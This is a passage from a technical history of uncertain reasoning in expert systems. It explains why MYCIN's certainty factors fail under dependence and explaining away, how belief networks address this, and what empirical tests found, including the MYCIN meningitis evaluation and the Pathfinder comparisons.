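Even when this condition holds, multiplying CFs isn't exact under Heckerman's definition. Suppose a sign appears in one in 7 patients with a disease and one in 21 without it, giving it a likelihood ratio of 3 and a CF of 0.67. A doctor thinks she may have seen the sign, and her report also has a likelihood ratio of 3, and so a CF of 0.67, for the sign's presence. MYCIN would multiply the two CFs and give the disease a CF of 0.44. By Bayes' theorem, the report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.17 for the disease, a CF of 0.15, because the sign is so rare that it probably isn't there even after the report. Heckerman calls the serial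 formula a close approximation in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, but he found considerable disagreement in his 1986 paper, which used the (L − 1)/(L + 1) scale. Each definition makes one of MYCIN's two main formulas exact and leaves the other approximate.

MYCIN's practice of ignoring a false premise is harder to defend. A prior is an average of the probabilities with and without a given fact, so if the fact's presence would raise the probability, its absence must lower it. Heckerman again uses the example of a person who likes solo backpacking trips, which count against being an extrovert. If extroverts are more likely to do social work, the trips should make social work less likely. With a CF of −0.4 for social work among people who are not extroverts, his formula lowers belief in it by 0.2, while MYCIN's leaves it unchanged. To fix this, the expert must supply a second number for every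 rule.

Taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or" also violates conditional independence, and Adams gives a simple case in which both rules fail. If two hypotheses exclude each other and each has a probability of 40%, the minimum and maximum are both 40%, but the chance that both hypotheses are true is zero and the chance that one of them is true is 80%.

Finally, the network of rules must form a tree, according to *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1985), the conference abstract of the same work. In a tree, only one path leads from any piece of evidence to any conclusion. If a patient's grimace supported both chest pain and anxiety, and each of these supported a heart attack, two paths would lead from the grimace to the heart attack, and parallel combination would count the grimace twice. MYCIN's network was not a tree, and its builders added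 special procedures to handle the extra paths.

### More than two hypotheses

A program that has to choose among several hypotheses can rarely meet the condition for parallel combination. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, considered three or more hypotheses of which exactly one is true. He proved that if the evidence is conditionally independent given each hypothesis and given the negation of each, as the pooling formula requires, at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis.

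The key step is short. Write the independence conditions for two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, under each of n hypotheses, and add them up. The result is:

(n − 2) × P(E₁) × P(E₂) = (n − 2) × P(E₁ and E₂)

With two hypotheses, both sides of the equation are zero, so it imposes no restriction. With three or more, E₁ and E₂ must be independent in the population as a whole, the same restriction Adams found in MYCIN's formulas. If two findings both favour a hypothesis, and are independent of each other both when it is true and when it is false, they cannot also be independent overall.

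Heckerman's example is an unknown aircraft that could be any of many types, with its airspeed, fuselage size and heat plume shape as clues. For a known type of aircraft, it may be reasonable to treat the clues as independent. But suppose an observer knows only that the aircraft is *not* a bomber, and that it is equally likely to be a fighter or an airliner. Suppose also that 10% of fighters look large and 10% fly slowly, while for airliners both figures are 90%. Half of the non-bombers look large and half fly slowly, so 25% would do both if the clues were independent. The actual figure is 41%, because a large non-bomber is probably an airliner and airliners are mostly slow. "Not a bomber" covers a mixture of types, so observing one clue changes the probability of the others.

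The naive Bayes programs that MYCIN's builders had rejected made weaker assumptions than the CF formula, because they needed independence only within each type. When MYCIN identified an organism, the many alternatives kept the priors small, so reading a CF as a belief did little harm, but Johnson's result ruled out the independence that the formula needed. For a yes-or-no question, that independence was possible, but the priors were large, so reading a CF as a belief could mislead.

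Many people who built expert systems seem not to have known this. Schocken (1987), in *On the Rational Scope of Probabilistic Rulebased Inference Systems*, describes a common belief that certainty factors suited complicated problems because, unlike Bayesian methods, they did not assume independence. He replied that whether two findings are independent is a fact about the field, and leaving it out of the notation does not change it. He thought that experienced builders dealt with dependence by adding intermediate conclusions until the remaining pieces of evidence were roughly independent. He suspected, though he admitted he had no firm evidence, that most builders simply applied the formulas anyway. Adams attributed MYCIN's success to its short chains of reasoning and simple hypotheses, and warned that the method would work less well in many other fields.

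### Doubt about the rule and the cost of a mistake

The single number on a MYCIN rule also had to express how much the expert trusted the rule. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* says that a CF of 0.2 could mean that the evidence raised the probability by 20%, or that the expert believed in some positive link but was only 20% certain of it. These are different states of knowledge, and MYCIN had no way to record which one a rule's 0.2 represented. One good study might show that the doubtful link was strong or did not exist, but would leave a well-measured weak link unchanged.

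A few CFs were purely statistical, such as those that related the cause of meningitis to the patient's age, but most combined probability with the experts' judgment of harms and benefits, including the consequences of a mistake. One rule, for example, suggested treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas* and left out several other organisms that can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics, so the experts raised its weight to make sure MYCIN considered it.

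The decision to treat may well have been right, since a doctor can sensibly treat a deadly infection that has a probability of only 10%. But a program that raises the 10% to get the right treatment no longer has a usable estimate of the probability. The combining formulas will count the danger as evidence, and other rules may build on the inflated number. If a safer drug appears, someone must find and change every CF that the danger of the disease influenced. Decision theory separates the probability of the disease from its danger. The program first estimates the probability, then compares the expected loss from treating with the expected loss from not treating.

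MYCIN's builders knew about most of these problems but argued that experts could not supply anything better than one number per rule. A rule writer who could be more precise, they said, would usually have prior and posterior probabilities and would not need certainty factors. This is a strong reply to anyone who wanted a full probability model from a doctor in 1975, but a weaker one to Heckerman, whose likelihood ratio is also one number. He suggested asking the expert to imagine that the hypothesis starts at 50% and to estimate its probability after the evidence. An answer of 75% means odds of 3 to 1 and therefore a likelihood ratio of 3. Experts may still answer badly, since people tend to stay too close to the starting point and to avoid extreme values, but the question has a definite meaning. The program would still need a prior for each hypothesis to calculate its probability, and chains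 would need the second number for a false premise.

In an exchange of messages in early 1976, Jan Aikins worried that if the group defined certainty factors (CFs) rigorously, doctors elsewhere would disagree with them and refuse to use MYCIN. Victor Yu answered that human lives were at stake, and that if a doctor on the East Coast had data against one of their CFs, the group needed to know. Shortliffe later criticized his own model in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, where he and Heckerman set out its theoretical and practical limits and recommended belief networks as a promising way to build expert systems.

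## How belief networks replaced separate uncertain rules

A program can apply a logical rule by looking only at the rule's premise, a property called modularity. Take the rule "if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect". Once the program knows that two lines are parallel, it can conclude that they do not intersect, however it learned that they are parallel (the principle of detachment) and whatever else it knows (the principle of locality). Heckerman credits Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, with dividing modularity into these two principles. MYCIN's builders applied both to rules with certainty factors (CFs), for which the principles often fail.

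Builders of expert systems liked rules partly because they could add or delete one without rewriting the rest. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013, originally from 1986), Heckerman and Horvitz distinguish between a program that still runs after such a change and one whose other rules also stay valid. Logical rules meet both conditions, but with uncertain rules the program may still run with wrong numbers on its other rules.

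*On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1987) gives an example of a rule for which no single certainty factor (CF) is always right. A woman holds one of three jars, chosen at random. One jar contains a black and a white jelly bean, another has two white ones, and the last has two black ones. She draws a bean, puts it back and draws again. If her first bean is black, the probability that she has the mixed jar stays at one-third, so the rule "if black, then mixed jar" should have a CF of 0. If she draws a white bean and then a black one, she must have the mixed jar, so the same rule should have a CF of 1.

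Heckerman traces the difference to information that an uncertain rule leaves out. A burglary doesn't always set off an alarm, because hidden mechanisms can stop it from sounding. A single number for the link summarises all those mechanisms and loses some information about them. Combining several such numbers can therefore give wrong results even if each number is right by itself.

### The earthquake

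Mr. Holmes's neighbours have both called to say that his burglar alarm is sounding. Their calls gave "the alarm is sounding" a CF of 0.95 and "there was a burglary" a CF of 0.94. Holmes remembers from the manual that an earthquake can set off the alarm. An earthquake would surely be on the news, so he turns on the radio. Heckerman adds a rule that a newscast about an earthquake supports "there was an earthquake" with a CF of 0.9998, and another that an earthquake supports "the alarm is sounding" with a CF of 0.95.

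Suppose the newscast does report an earthquake. The rules give:

alarm, from the newscast: 0.9998 × 0.95 = 0.95

alarm, from the newscast and the calls: 0.95 + 0.95 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.9975

burglary: 0.99 × 0.9975 = 0.99

The CF for the alarm should rise, because Holmes now has another reason to think it sounded. But the CF for a burglary also rises, from 0.94 to 0.99, when it should fall. An earthquake would account for the alarm, so the alarm is now weaker evidence of a burglary. The newscast alone would have given a burglary a CF of 0.94, as much as the two neighbours' calls together.

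This is a failure of detachment. Holmes's belief in the alarm should raise his belief in a burglary if it came from the neighbours' calls, but not if it came from the earthquake. Pearl calls inference from effect to cause diagnostic, and inference from cause to effect predictive. A program can follow one diagnostic step with another, going from the calls to the alarm to a burglary, but it should not follow a predictive step with a diagnostic one, going from the earthquake to the alarm to a burglary.

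An obvious repair is to add a rule that an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, with a CF of −0.7. Heckerman objects that this rule would apply even if nobody had called, when an earthquake is no evidence about burglars, so it violates locality. With his numbers, the rule also fails to fix the original case. The newscast still supports a burglary through the alarm, and the new rule only lowers the CF from 0.99 to 0.96, which is higher than before Holmes turned on the radio. Giving the rule a CF of about −0.93 would correct that case. But the rule would then also count heavily against a burglary if Holmes were at home and could hear that the alarm was silent, when the news should make almost no difference.

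A full repair needs a separate rule for every combination of observations. Heckerman and Horvitz write these rules out for a version of the story with one neighbour. A call without a newscast supports a burglary with a CF of 0.8, and a call with a newscast supports it with a CF of only 0.1. Without a call, the CF is −0.01 with a newscast and −0.05 without one. These rules can give sensible answers, but they no longer show that a burglary and an earthquake are two possible causes of the alarm. The number of rules also doubles with each yes-or-no observation, so three observations need eight rules and ten need 1,024. If the radio report were garbled and Holmes had to piece it together from many small clues, each clue would count as another observation.

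Large sets of rules were already hard to maintain. In the *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter* (1988), the statistician David Hand repeats an account of R1, a successful expert system for configuring computers. R1 grew from 450 rules to about 5,000 and was profitable, but at about 7,000 its owners could no longer manage or modify it.

### The alarm as a network

A belief network represents the causes directly. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second may depend on the first. The arrows must not form a cycle. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of its parents, which are the nodes with arrows into it. In Heckerman's network for Mr. Holmes, burglary and earthquake both have arrows to the alarm, the alarm has an arrow to each neighbour's call, and the earthquake has an arrow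 to the newscast. The network needs these twelve probabilities:

| Event | Parents | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | None | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | None | 0.0003 |
| Alarm sounds | Burglary, earthquake | 0.01 with neither, 0.95 with a burglary only, 0.2 with an earthquake only, 0.96 with both |
| Newscast | Earthquake | 0.9 with an earthquake, 0.0002 without |
| Watson calls | Alarm | 0.8 if it sounds, 0.4 if not |
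| Gibbons calls | Alarm | 0.4 if it sounds, 0.04 if not |

A missing arrow represents an assumption of conditional independence. There is no arrow from burglary to Watson's call because Holmes believes that a burglary affects the call only through the alarm. Heckerman and Horvitz note that Holmes would need that arrow if he suspected Watson of being the thief.

The tables and the missing arrows together fix the probability of every possible combination of events. Writing each variable as its initial, with N for the newscast:

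P(B, E, A, N, W, G) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A|B, E) × P(N|E) × P(W|A) × P(G|A)

Six yes-or-no variables have 64 combinations, so without the independence claims Holmes would have to supply 63 numbers instead of twelve. The probability of a burglary given some evidence is the total probability of the combinations that fit the evidence and include a burglary, divided by the total probability of all the combinations that fit the evidence.

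The two phone calls are easy to work out by hand. Before any evidence, the alarm has a probability of 0.0102, nearly all of it from false alarms. Both neighbours call with a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 if the alarm is sounding and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 20, which raises the probability of the alarm to 0.17. For a burglary, the calculation has to allow for the alarm being silent or false:

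calls if there is a burglary: 0.95 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 0.016 = 0.305

calls if there is no burglary: 0.01 × 0.32 + 0.99 × 0.016 = 0.019

likelihood ratio: 0.305 / 0.019 = 16

The probability of a burglary therefore rises from 0.0001 to 0.0016. Under Heckerman's definition, a likelihood ratio of 16 is a CF of 15/16, or 0.94, the same value the old rules gave. The CF formulas handled the two calls correctly, but the result is only an update to the prior probability. Reading 0.94 as the probability of a burglary would overstate it by a factor of almost 600. Burglaries are so rare, and false alarms so much more common, that the probability would still be below 1% even if Holmes heard the alarm himself.

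The network can now take in the newscast:

| What Holmes has heard | Earthquake | Alarm | Burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0003 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Both calls | 0.0012 | 0.170 | 0.0016 |
| Both calls and the newscast | 0.845 | 0.730 | 0.0006 |
| The newscast only | 0.575 | 0.119 | 0.0001 |

After the newscast, the alarm becomes much more likely and a burglary less likely. A burglary is still about six times as likely as it was at the start, because the calls remain some evidence for it. Without the calls, the newscast wouldn't change the probability of a burglary.

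These probabilities also show why no single number would work for the patch rule. Converted to a CF, the newscast's effect on belief in a burglary is −0.63 if both neighbours have called, −0.47 if Holmes has heard only from Mrs. Gibbons, −0.09 if he has heard only from Dr. Watson, and zero if he has no information about the alarm. The network needs no rule for any of these cases, because the values follow from the twelve probabilities.

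Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, describes this pattern as one cause "explaining away" the evidence for another. He observes that doctors reason the same way, treating evidence for one disease as making others less likely, even though a patient may have two at once. A belief network can represent this without making the diseases mutually exclusive. Two diseases can be independent in the population, yet when a patient has a symptom that both cause, evidence for one makes the other less likely.

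Pearl also gives a way to read such dependencies from the arrows. If a path between two variables runs through a chain or a common cause, learning the state of the middle variable blocks it. If two arrows meet at a common effect, the path is blocked until someone learns the state of the effect or of something downstream of it. The calls are downstream of the alarm, so once they arrive, news about an earthquake affects belief in a burglary.

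A network also keeps a limited form of modularity. Heckerman and Horvitz imagine that Holmes realises it is April Fools' Day and remembers the trick he played on his neighbour a year earlier. If he had a rule for every combination of observations, this new fact would double the number of rules. In the network, he adds one node with an arrow to the phone call and reassesses only the probabilities of the call. The other nodes' probability tables stay valid because their parents have not changed.

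### Stating independence first

Many researchers had doubted that probability could work at this scale. In *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) recall two practical objections: a complex application would need an enormous joint distribution, and the program would then have to calculate with it efficiently. Conditional independence made both problems manageable.

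Pearl's method starts with the independence claims because people find them easier to make than numerical estimates. A person may hesitate to put a number on the link between two events but can usually say at once whether learning about one would change their belief in the other. The expert puts the variables in some order, picks the earlier variables that directly influence each one, and only then estimates the numbers. Careless estimates cannot change the independence claims, and any probabilities entered in the tables form a single consistent distribution, a guarantee that MYCIN's experts did not have.

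Spiegelhalter and colleagues used this approach for CHILD, a network for diagnosing heart disease in newborn "blue" babies from details that doctors reported by telephone to a London hospital. An earlier network, in which the disease influenced every finding directly, had given disappointing results. CHILD added the physiology in between, such as blood flow to the lungs and the mixing of blood in the heart. Its 20 variables needed 230 numbers. Without any independence claims, they would have needed more than a million, even if each had only two possible values. The network also separates a finding from the report of it. For example, the experts estimated that a referring doctor would report one sign on the heart tracing in 5% of babies who did not have it, and miss it in 10% of those who did.

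MYCIN's rules ran from symptoms to diseases because the program used them in that order. Heckerman cites work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggesting that people are more comfortable judging the chance of an effect given its cause. Such judgements are also more stable, because how often a disease produces a fever depends mainly on the disease, while how often a fever means that disease also depends on how common other causes of fever are. In a belief network, the expert can draw an arrow in either direction, and the program can reason both ways along it.

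Pointing the arrows from effect to cause can also add many links to a network. In Pearl's example, a detector goes off if any of several tossed coins comes up heads. Arrows from the coins to the detector are enough. If the expert draws the arrows from the detector to the coins instead, every pair of coins also needs a link, because once the detector has gone off, seeing tails on one coin makes heads more likely on the rest.

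### Passing messages without counting evidence twice

Pearl wanted each node to update its belief by exchanging messages only with its neighbours. But a stronger belief in a disease makes its symptoms more probable, which in turn makes the disease more probable. If two nodes kept sending each other their latest beliefs, both beliefs could rise to near certainty without any new evidence.

His example is a murder trial with three suspects. The court's belief about who is the killer stands at 80%, 10% and 10%. The killer was the last person to hold the weapon with a probability of 80%, and each of the others with a probability of 10%. Before any fingerprint evidence, the probability that the first suspect held the weapon last is therefore:

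0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66

A laboratory then reports on the fingerprints, with likelihoods of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for the three suspects. This raises the probability that the first suspect was the last to hold the weapon to 74%. The node for the weapon sends a message to the node for the killer, which raises the belief that the first suspect is guilty from 80% to 84%.

If the node for the killer now sent its new 84% back as though it were fresh information, the probability that the first suspect held the weapon last would rise from 74% to 76%, because the network would have counted the laboratory report twice. Pearl prevents this by having each node store the support from its causes separately from the support from its effects, so that a message to a neighbour leaves out whatever came from that neighbour. Here, the node for the killer sends back the original 80%, 10% and 10%,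 and the probability stays at 74%.

These messages give exact answers in a network that has at most one path between any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. If all the nodes work at once, the time they need grows only with the length of the longest path. The alarm network has this form, but if an earthquake could also bring down Mrs. Gibbons's telephone line, there would be two paths from the earthquake to her call, one through the alarm and one direct. Messages could then circulate around the loop indefinitely, and Pearl warns that they would not settle on the right answer.

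Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a general solution in 1988. Their program groups variables into overlapping clusters and arranges the clusters in a tree, now called a junction tree. It then passes messages along the tree, as in Pearl's method, and produces exact answers. In the example with the telephone line, one cluster would contain burglary, earthquake and alarm, and another would contain earthquake, alarm and Gibbons's call. The message between them gives a value for each combination of earthquake and alarm, which preserves the dependence between the two.

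### What networks cost

A network needs more numbers than a set of rules with one CF each. The alarm story takes five CFs as rules and twelve probabilities as a network. A node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, so ten parents would require 1,024. Experts can often avoid this by assuming that the causes act separately, as in the noisy-OR, which needs only about one number per parent. In the alarm network, one can calculate the probability that the alarm sounds if there is both a burglary and an earthquake from the other three entries in its table:

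1 − (0.05 × 0.8) / 0.99 = 0.96

This matches Heckerman's figure, so Holmes could have left that question out.

Even a small belief network could need many probabilities. In the discussion of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper, the statistician Frank Critchley counted 1,161 independent numbers in a 25-node, single-muscle version of MUNIN, a network for interpreting electrical tests on muscles and nerves. He expected later networks to need hundreds of thousands. The project's own paper, *MUNIN*, reports that its builders used models of how the diseases work to reduce the number of probabilities they had to estimate. Critchley also worried about how confident the output would look: "What naive user is going to argue when 0.78653 flashes up?" A network keeps its probabilities consistent with one another, but the experts may still have estimated them badly or left out an arrow.

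Heckerman and Horvitz reply that belief networks should be compared with rules that capture the same dependencies. Such rules usually take at least as much work as a belief network, because they need an entry for each combination of observations. Using one certainty factor per rule takes less work only because it leaves those dependencies out.

Calculation can also become too slow. A densely connected network may force the program to use large clusters, and the number of combinations grows quickly with cluster size, from 1,024 for ten yes-or-no variables to more than a billion for 30. Exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Frank Kelly, who opened the 1988 discussion, took MUNIN as a sign that clusters would often stay small enough in practice. For other networks, he recommended approximations, such as simulating many random cases that fit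 the evidence and counting how often the hypothesis is true.

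## Tests of certainty factors against probability

The certainty factors (CFs) in MYCIN did not distinguish changes in belief from degrees of belief, relied on independence assumptions that rarely held, and could not represent one cause explaining away another. Yet the program chose antibiotics about as well as specialists did.

### MYCIN against physicians

*The Problem of Evaluation* describes three evaluations of MYCIN's advice by the program's builders. In the first two, specialists reviewed the advice on patients with blood infections, and a majority of them approved it in about 75% of cases. The builders had wanted approval in at least 90% of cases before doctors used the program. But the reviewers knew that a computer had produced the advice, and one objected that the program had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. No one knew how often specialists would approve of each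 other's prescriptions, either.

A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases for the third study, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a computer program.

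| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
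| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member, and the study used only ten cases. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, later found that two judges gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59% of the time. When he scored the judges' own prescriptions in the same way, half of the judges did better than MYCIN. The study is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed as well as specialists, but not that it prescribed better.

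MYCIN's good result on meningitis is weaker evidence about certainty factors, because the judges rated the drugs and never saw the program's degrees of belief. Yu and colleagues gave four reasons for the result, none of which concerns the formulas for combining certainty factors: MYCIN's knowledge of meningitis was very detailed, it never forgot a rare disease, its rules came from experienced clinicians, and the group kept it up to date.

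### Rounding the numbers

In 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact CFs mattered. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that they reran the ten meningitis cases after rounding each rule's CF to a coarser scale. On the coarsest scale, a positive CF could become only 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Rule CFs rounded to steps of | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
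|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 |

The treatments were stable partly because of how MYCIN used its rules. Its chains of reasoning were short, and premises were often certain, so multiplying CFs along a chain changed little. Most conclusions also rested on a single rule, so the pooling formula was needed for only a few key quantities. In addition, one drug can cover many organisms, so a patient could get the same treatment even if the list of suspected organisms changed.

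Apart from those of rules that were certain, the CFs clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, and few were negative. The builders suspected that experts thought mainly in terms of strong and weak associations. This clustering probably helps to explain the results in the table. Rounding to steps of 0.1 or 0.2 leaves both common values unchanged, and rounding to thirds moves them only to 0.67 and 0.33. Rounding to halves turns 0.8 into 1 (certainty) and 0.2 into 0, and it changed nearly all the organism lists.

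Clancey and Cooper changed the numbers on the rules but kept the formula that combined them, so their experiment doesn't show whether Bayes' theorem would have produced better lists. It did convince MYCIN's builders that a rule writer need not worry about the difference between 0.7 and 0.8. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book on the system, they concluded that experts needed only four or five grades of evidence. They trusted the formulas to sort hypotheses into high, medium, low or no support, but not to rank them within a group.

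They added that the method depended on having few rules for each conclusion. Twenty rules with CFs of 0.2 can bring a hypothesis to 0.99, making it hard to distinguish from one with excellent evidence. The builders had nevertheless written overlapping rules on purpose, so that MYCIN could still reach a conclusion when some data were missing. They knew this conflicted with the independence assumption and tried to compensate by grouping related evidence and adjusting the CFs.

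### Strain on the rule base

The group's e-mails from early 1976 show how hard this became as the program grew. Carli Scott reported that Victor Yu had given his meningitis rules small CFs that were meant to add up, and had adjusted them until they worked with the 0.2 cut-off and the combining formula. Once he had settled on a scale, he stopped adjusting the CFs. If the program then gave a poor answer, he looked for missing medical information instead.

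Bruce Buchanan was sure the rules worked, but he didn't want Yu to depend on a formula that the group hoped to improve soon. Clancey argued that anyone who altered a small certainty factor to improve the program's output was no longer treating the rule as an independent piece of knowledge.

Jan Aikins asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's system, which seemed fragile. Yu replied that adding a rule to MYCIN was easy but justifying it was hard, and that the difficulties began when the program recommended the wrong treatment. He thought his scale would help the Boston doctor by providing reference points. He said a newcomer's rule was more likely to cause trouble among the older rules for blood infections, because those had no such guidelines. When Aikins complained that certainty factors were taking time away from medical knowledge, Yu cited the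 passage in Matthew about the man who built his house on sand.

On either view, the doctor in Boston would have to know how the group had weighted its existing rules. Writing a truly modular rule would require only medical knowledge. But the later rounding experiment suggests that Yu's fine distinctions had little effect on treatment. If his rules still had the same CFs in 1979, rounding to steps of 0.2 would have changed each 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 to either 0 or 0.2, yet none of the ten treatments changed.

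### Three methods in Pathfinder

At workshops in the 1980s, some researchers argued that the choice of inference method made little difference in large, practical systems. David Heckerman had reason to doubt this from his work on Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from features they saw under a microscope. His group switched the program to a Bayesian method without telling the expert who had supplied its knowledge. After running several cases, the expert said, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

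Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, a study from 1988, followed this up with a formal test. All three methods used the same probabilities from the same expert:

- Simple Bayes assumed that the findings were independent given each disease.
- The odds-likelihood method also assumed independence given the absence of each disease. It multiplied likelihood ratios, which is equivalent to pooling CFs under Heckerman's definition, and then rescaled the results to add up to 100%.
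- The "naive Dempster–Shafer" method, loosely based on a theory of belief of that name, took the probability of a disease given each finding and pooled these probabilities with MYCIN's formula for supporting evidence.

A pathology resident entered the features of 26 difficult cases. Heckerman later dropped two because the expert found the observations confusing. The expert rated each method's output from 0 to 10 without being told which method had produced it. He also said what risk of immediate death he would accept to avoid each possible misdiagnosis. Heckerman used these answers to express the harm from diagnostic errors in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death.

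| Method | Expert's rating | Best diagnosis chosen, out of 24 | Average loss from errors, in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

Using the third method was as bad as adding a 1% risk of death. It repeated a mistake MYCIN's builders had made when they asked experts how strongly to believe in a disease given a finding, instead of how much the finding should change that belief. If a disease has a prior of 10%, ten irrelevant findings should leave it at 10%, but this method raises its score to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The method also couldn't use evidence against a disease, so the score stayed the same even when a finding ruled the disease out.

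The difference between simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method is subtler. Suppose three diseases have equal priors, and a patient has ten findings that each occur in 80% of patients with the first disease, 60% with the second and 20% with the third. Simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 95% and the second 5%. The odds-likelihood method compares each disease with the average of the other two. The findings are more common in the second disease than in that average, so they count in its favour. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, the first disease gets 57% and the second 43%.

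This flattening usually made the output worse, but the expert preferred the flattened output in five of the 24 cases. Heckerman thought some findings in those cases were related in ways the program didn't represent. Simple Bayes counted the shared evidence twice and produced probabilities that were too extreme, which the flattening partly corrected.

The expert rated the formula closest to MYCIN's about one point lower, and the study found no measurable increase in harm to patients. The difference in ratings was statistically weak (p = 0.07). The study also covered only one field and relied on one expert for the probabilities, the ratings and the values placed on outcomes. It did not test serial combination, because Pathfinder reasoned directly from findings to diseases.

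### Adding the missing dependencies

The next version of Pathfinder used a belief network to represent dependencies among the findings. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared it with the first version, which used simple Bayes, on 53 cases. Since neither version used CFs, the study measured the value of representing dependence. The expert's average rating rose from 7.99 to 8.94, and the number of diagnoses that matched the best choice rose from 47 to 50. The average loss fell from 340 micromorts to 16, but there were so few errors to compare that this difference reached a significance level of only 0.08.

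The network took about 85 hours to build, compared with 48 for the first version. The expert was willing to pay $20 per micromort, which made the improvement worth about $6,000 per case, so the extra work would pay for itself after three cases.

Heckerman and Nathwani then looked at the 12 cases in which the network did clearly better. Representing dependencies had helped in eight of them, but in only three had the pathologist entered findings that depended on each other. In the other five, the expert had given better probabilities because the network required easier judgments. For instance, he judged the colour of a cell's cytoplasm separately for each type of cell, instead of averaging over the types in his head. In two cases the network did better only because the expert had learned more since the first version.

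The expert in this study was Nathwani himself, and a diagnosis counted as correct if it matched his judgement of the list of findings. The comparison could therefore show how closely each version agreed with him, but not whether either diagnosed better than he did.

### Several diseases at once

Pathfinder could assume that a lymph node had only one disease. Heckerman and Shwe (2013) dropped that assumption in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, a study from the 1990s. They used 20 difficult cases from the *American Journal of Medicine* in which an autopsy had established the diagnosis, and 11 of the patients had more than one disorder. They built three models from one knowledge base of about 600 diseases: simple Bayes, a noisy-OR network, and a model equivalent to MYCIN's pooling formula that updated each disease separately.

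In the first case, a patient with four disorders, the CF-equivalent model gave a probability above 50% to 43 of the 50 diseases that the network ranked highest. The network gave five of them a probability above 50%, and simple Bayes gave none. Simple Bayes underestimates the probabilities when a patient has several diseases, because it makes them add up to 100%. The CF-equivalent model overestimates them, because it doesn't lower the probability of one disease when another already accounts for the evidence.

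Overall, the network's probabilities agreed best with the autopsies, although simple Bayes did better in some cases with a single disease. But the network was far from reliable, and in three cases it ranked the true diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th. It took up to three hours per case on a desktop computer of the time, while the other models took less than a second.

This is the clearest evidence against MYCIN's pooling formula in these comparisons. The formula's errors were large and went in the direction that theory predicts. MYCIN may have avoided the worst of them because its conclusions usually rested on few rules, whereas each of these 20 patients had at least 18 positive findings.

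### Evidence for simpler methods

A method can also fail because people find it hard to supply the right numbers. Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, an experiment from around 1990, trained 60 employees of an aerospace company to diagnose an imaginary machine. The machine usually malfunctioned if its temperature and pressure were both high, and usually worked otherwise. Once participants were right about 85% of the time, each of them built a small expert system using one of six methods. All six did well when the two readings agreed, but the results varied widely when only one was high:

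| Method | Correct when readings agree | Correct when only one is high |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN (certainty factors) | 90% | 31% |
| PROSPECTOR | 85% | 26% |
| Simple probability | 87% | 74% |
| Linear regression | 85% | 53% |
| Fuzzy sets | 84% | 57% |
| Dempster–Shafer | 93% | 60% |

The machine was working in 80% of the mixed cases, so a system that always answered "working" would have done better on those cases than all six systems. The participants who used EMYCIN had judged these cases as well as the others during training, but their systems overestimated the chance of a malfunction. Writing a separate rule for each reading could cause this. If high temperature and high pressure each support a malfunction with a CF of 0.6, the two together give a sensible 0.84, but either one alone still gives 0.6. A single rule requiring both readings to be high would avoid this problem. At least one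 participant with each method built a very accurate system.

PROSPECTOR was based on probabilities but did even worse than EMYCIN, so the trouble was not specific to CFs. Vaughan and colleagues think that people struggled to see how the numbers on separate rules would interact. With the simple probability method, participants avoided this problem by estimating directly how often the machine failed for each combination of readings, which was practical because there were only two readings. Participants rated all the methods about equally easy to use, so their impressions did not reveal the problem.

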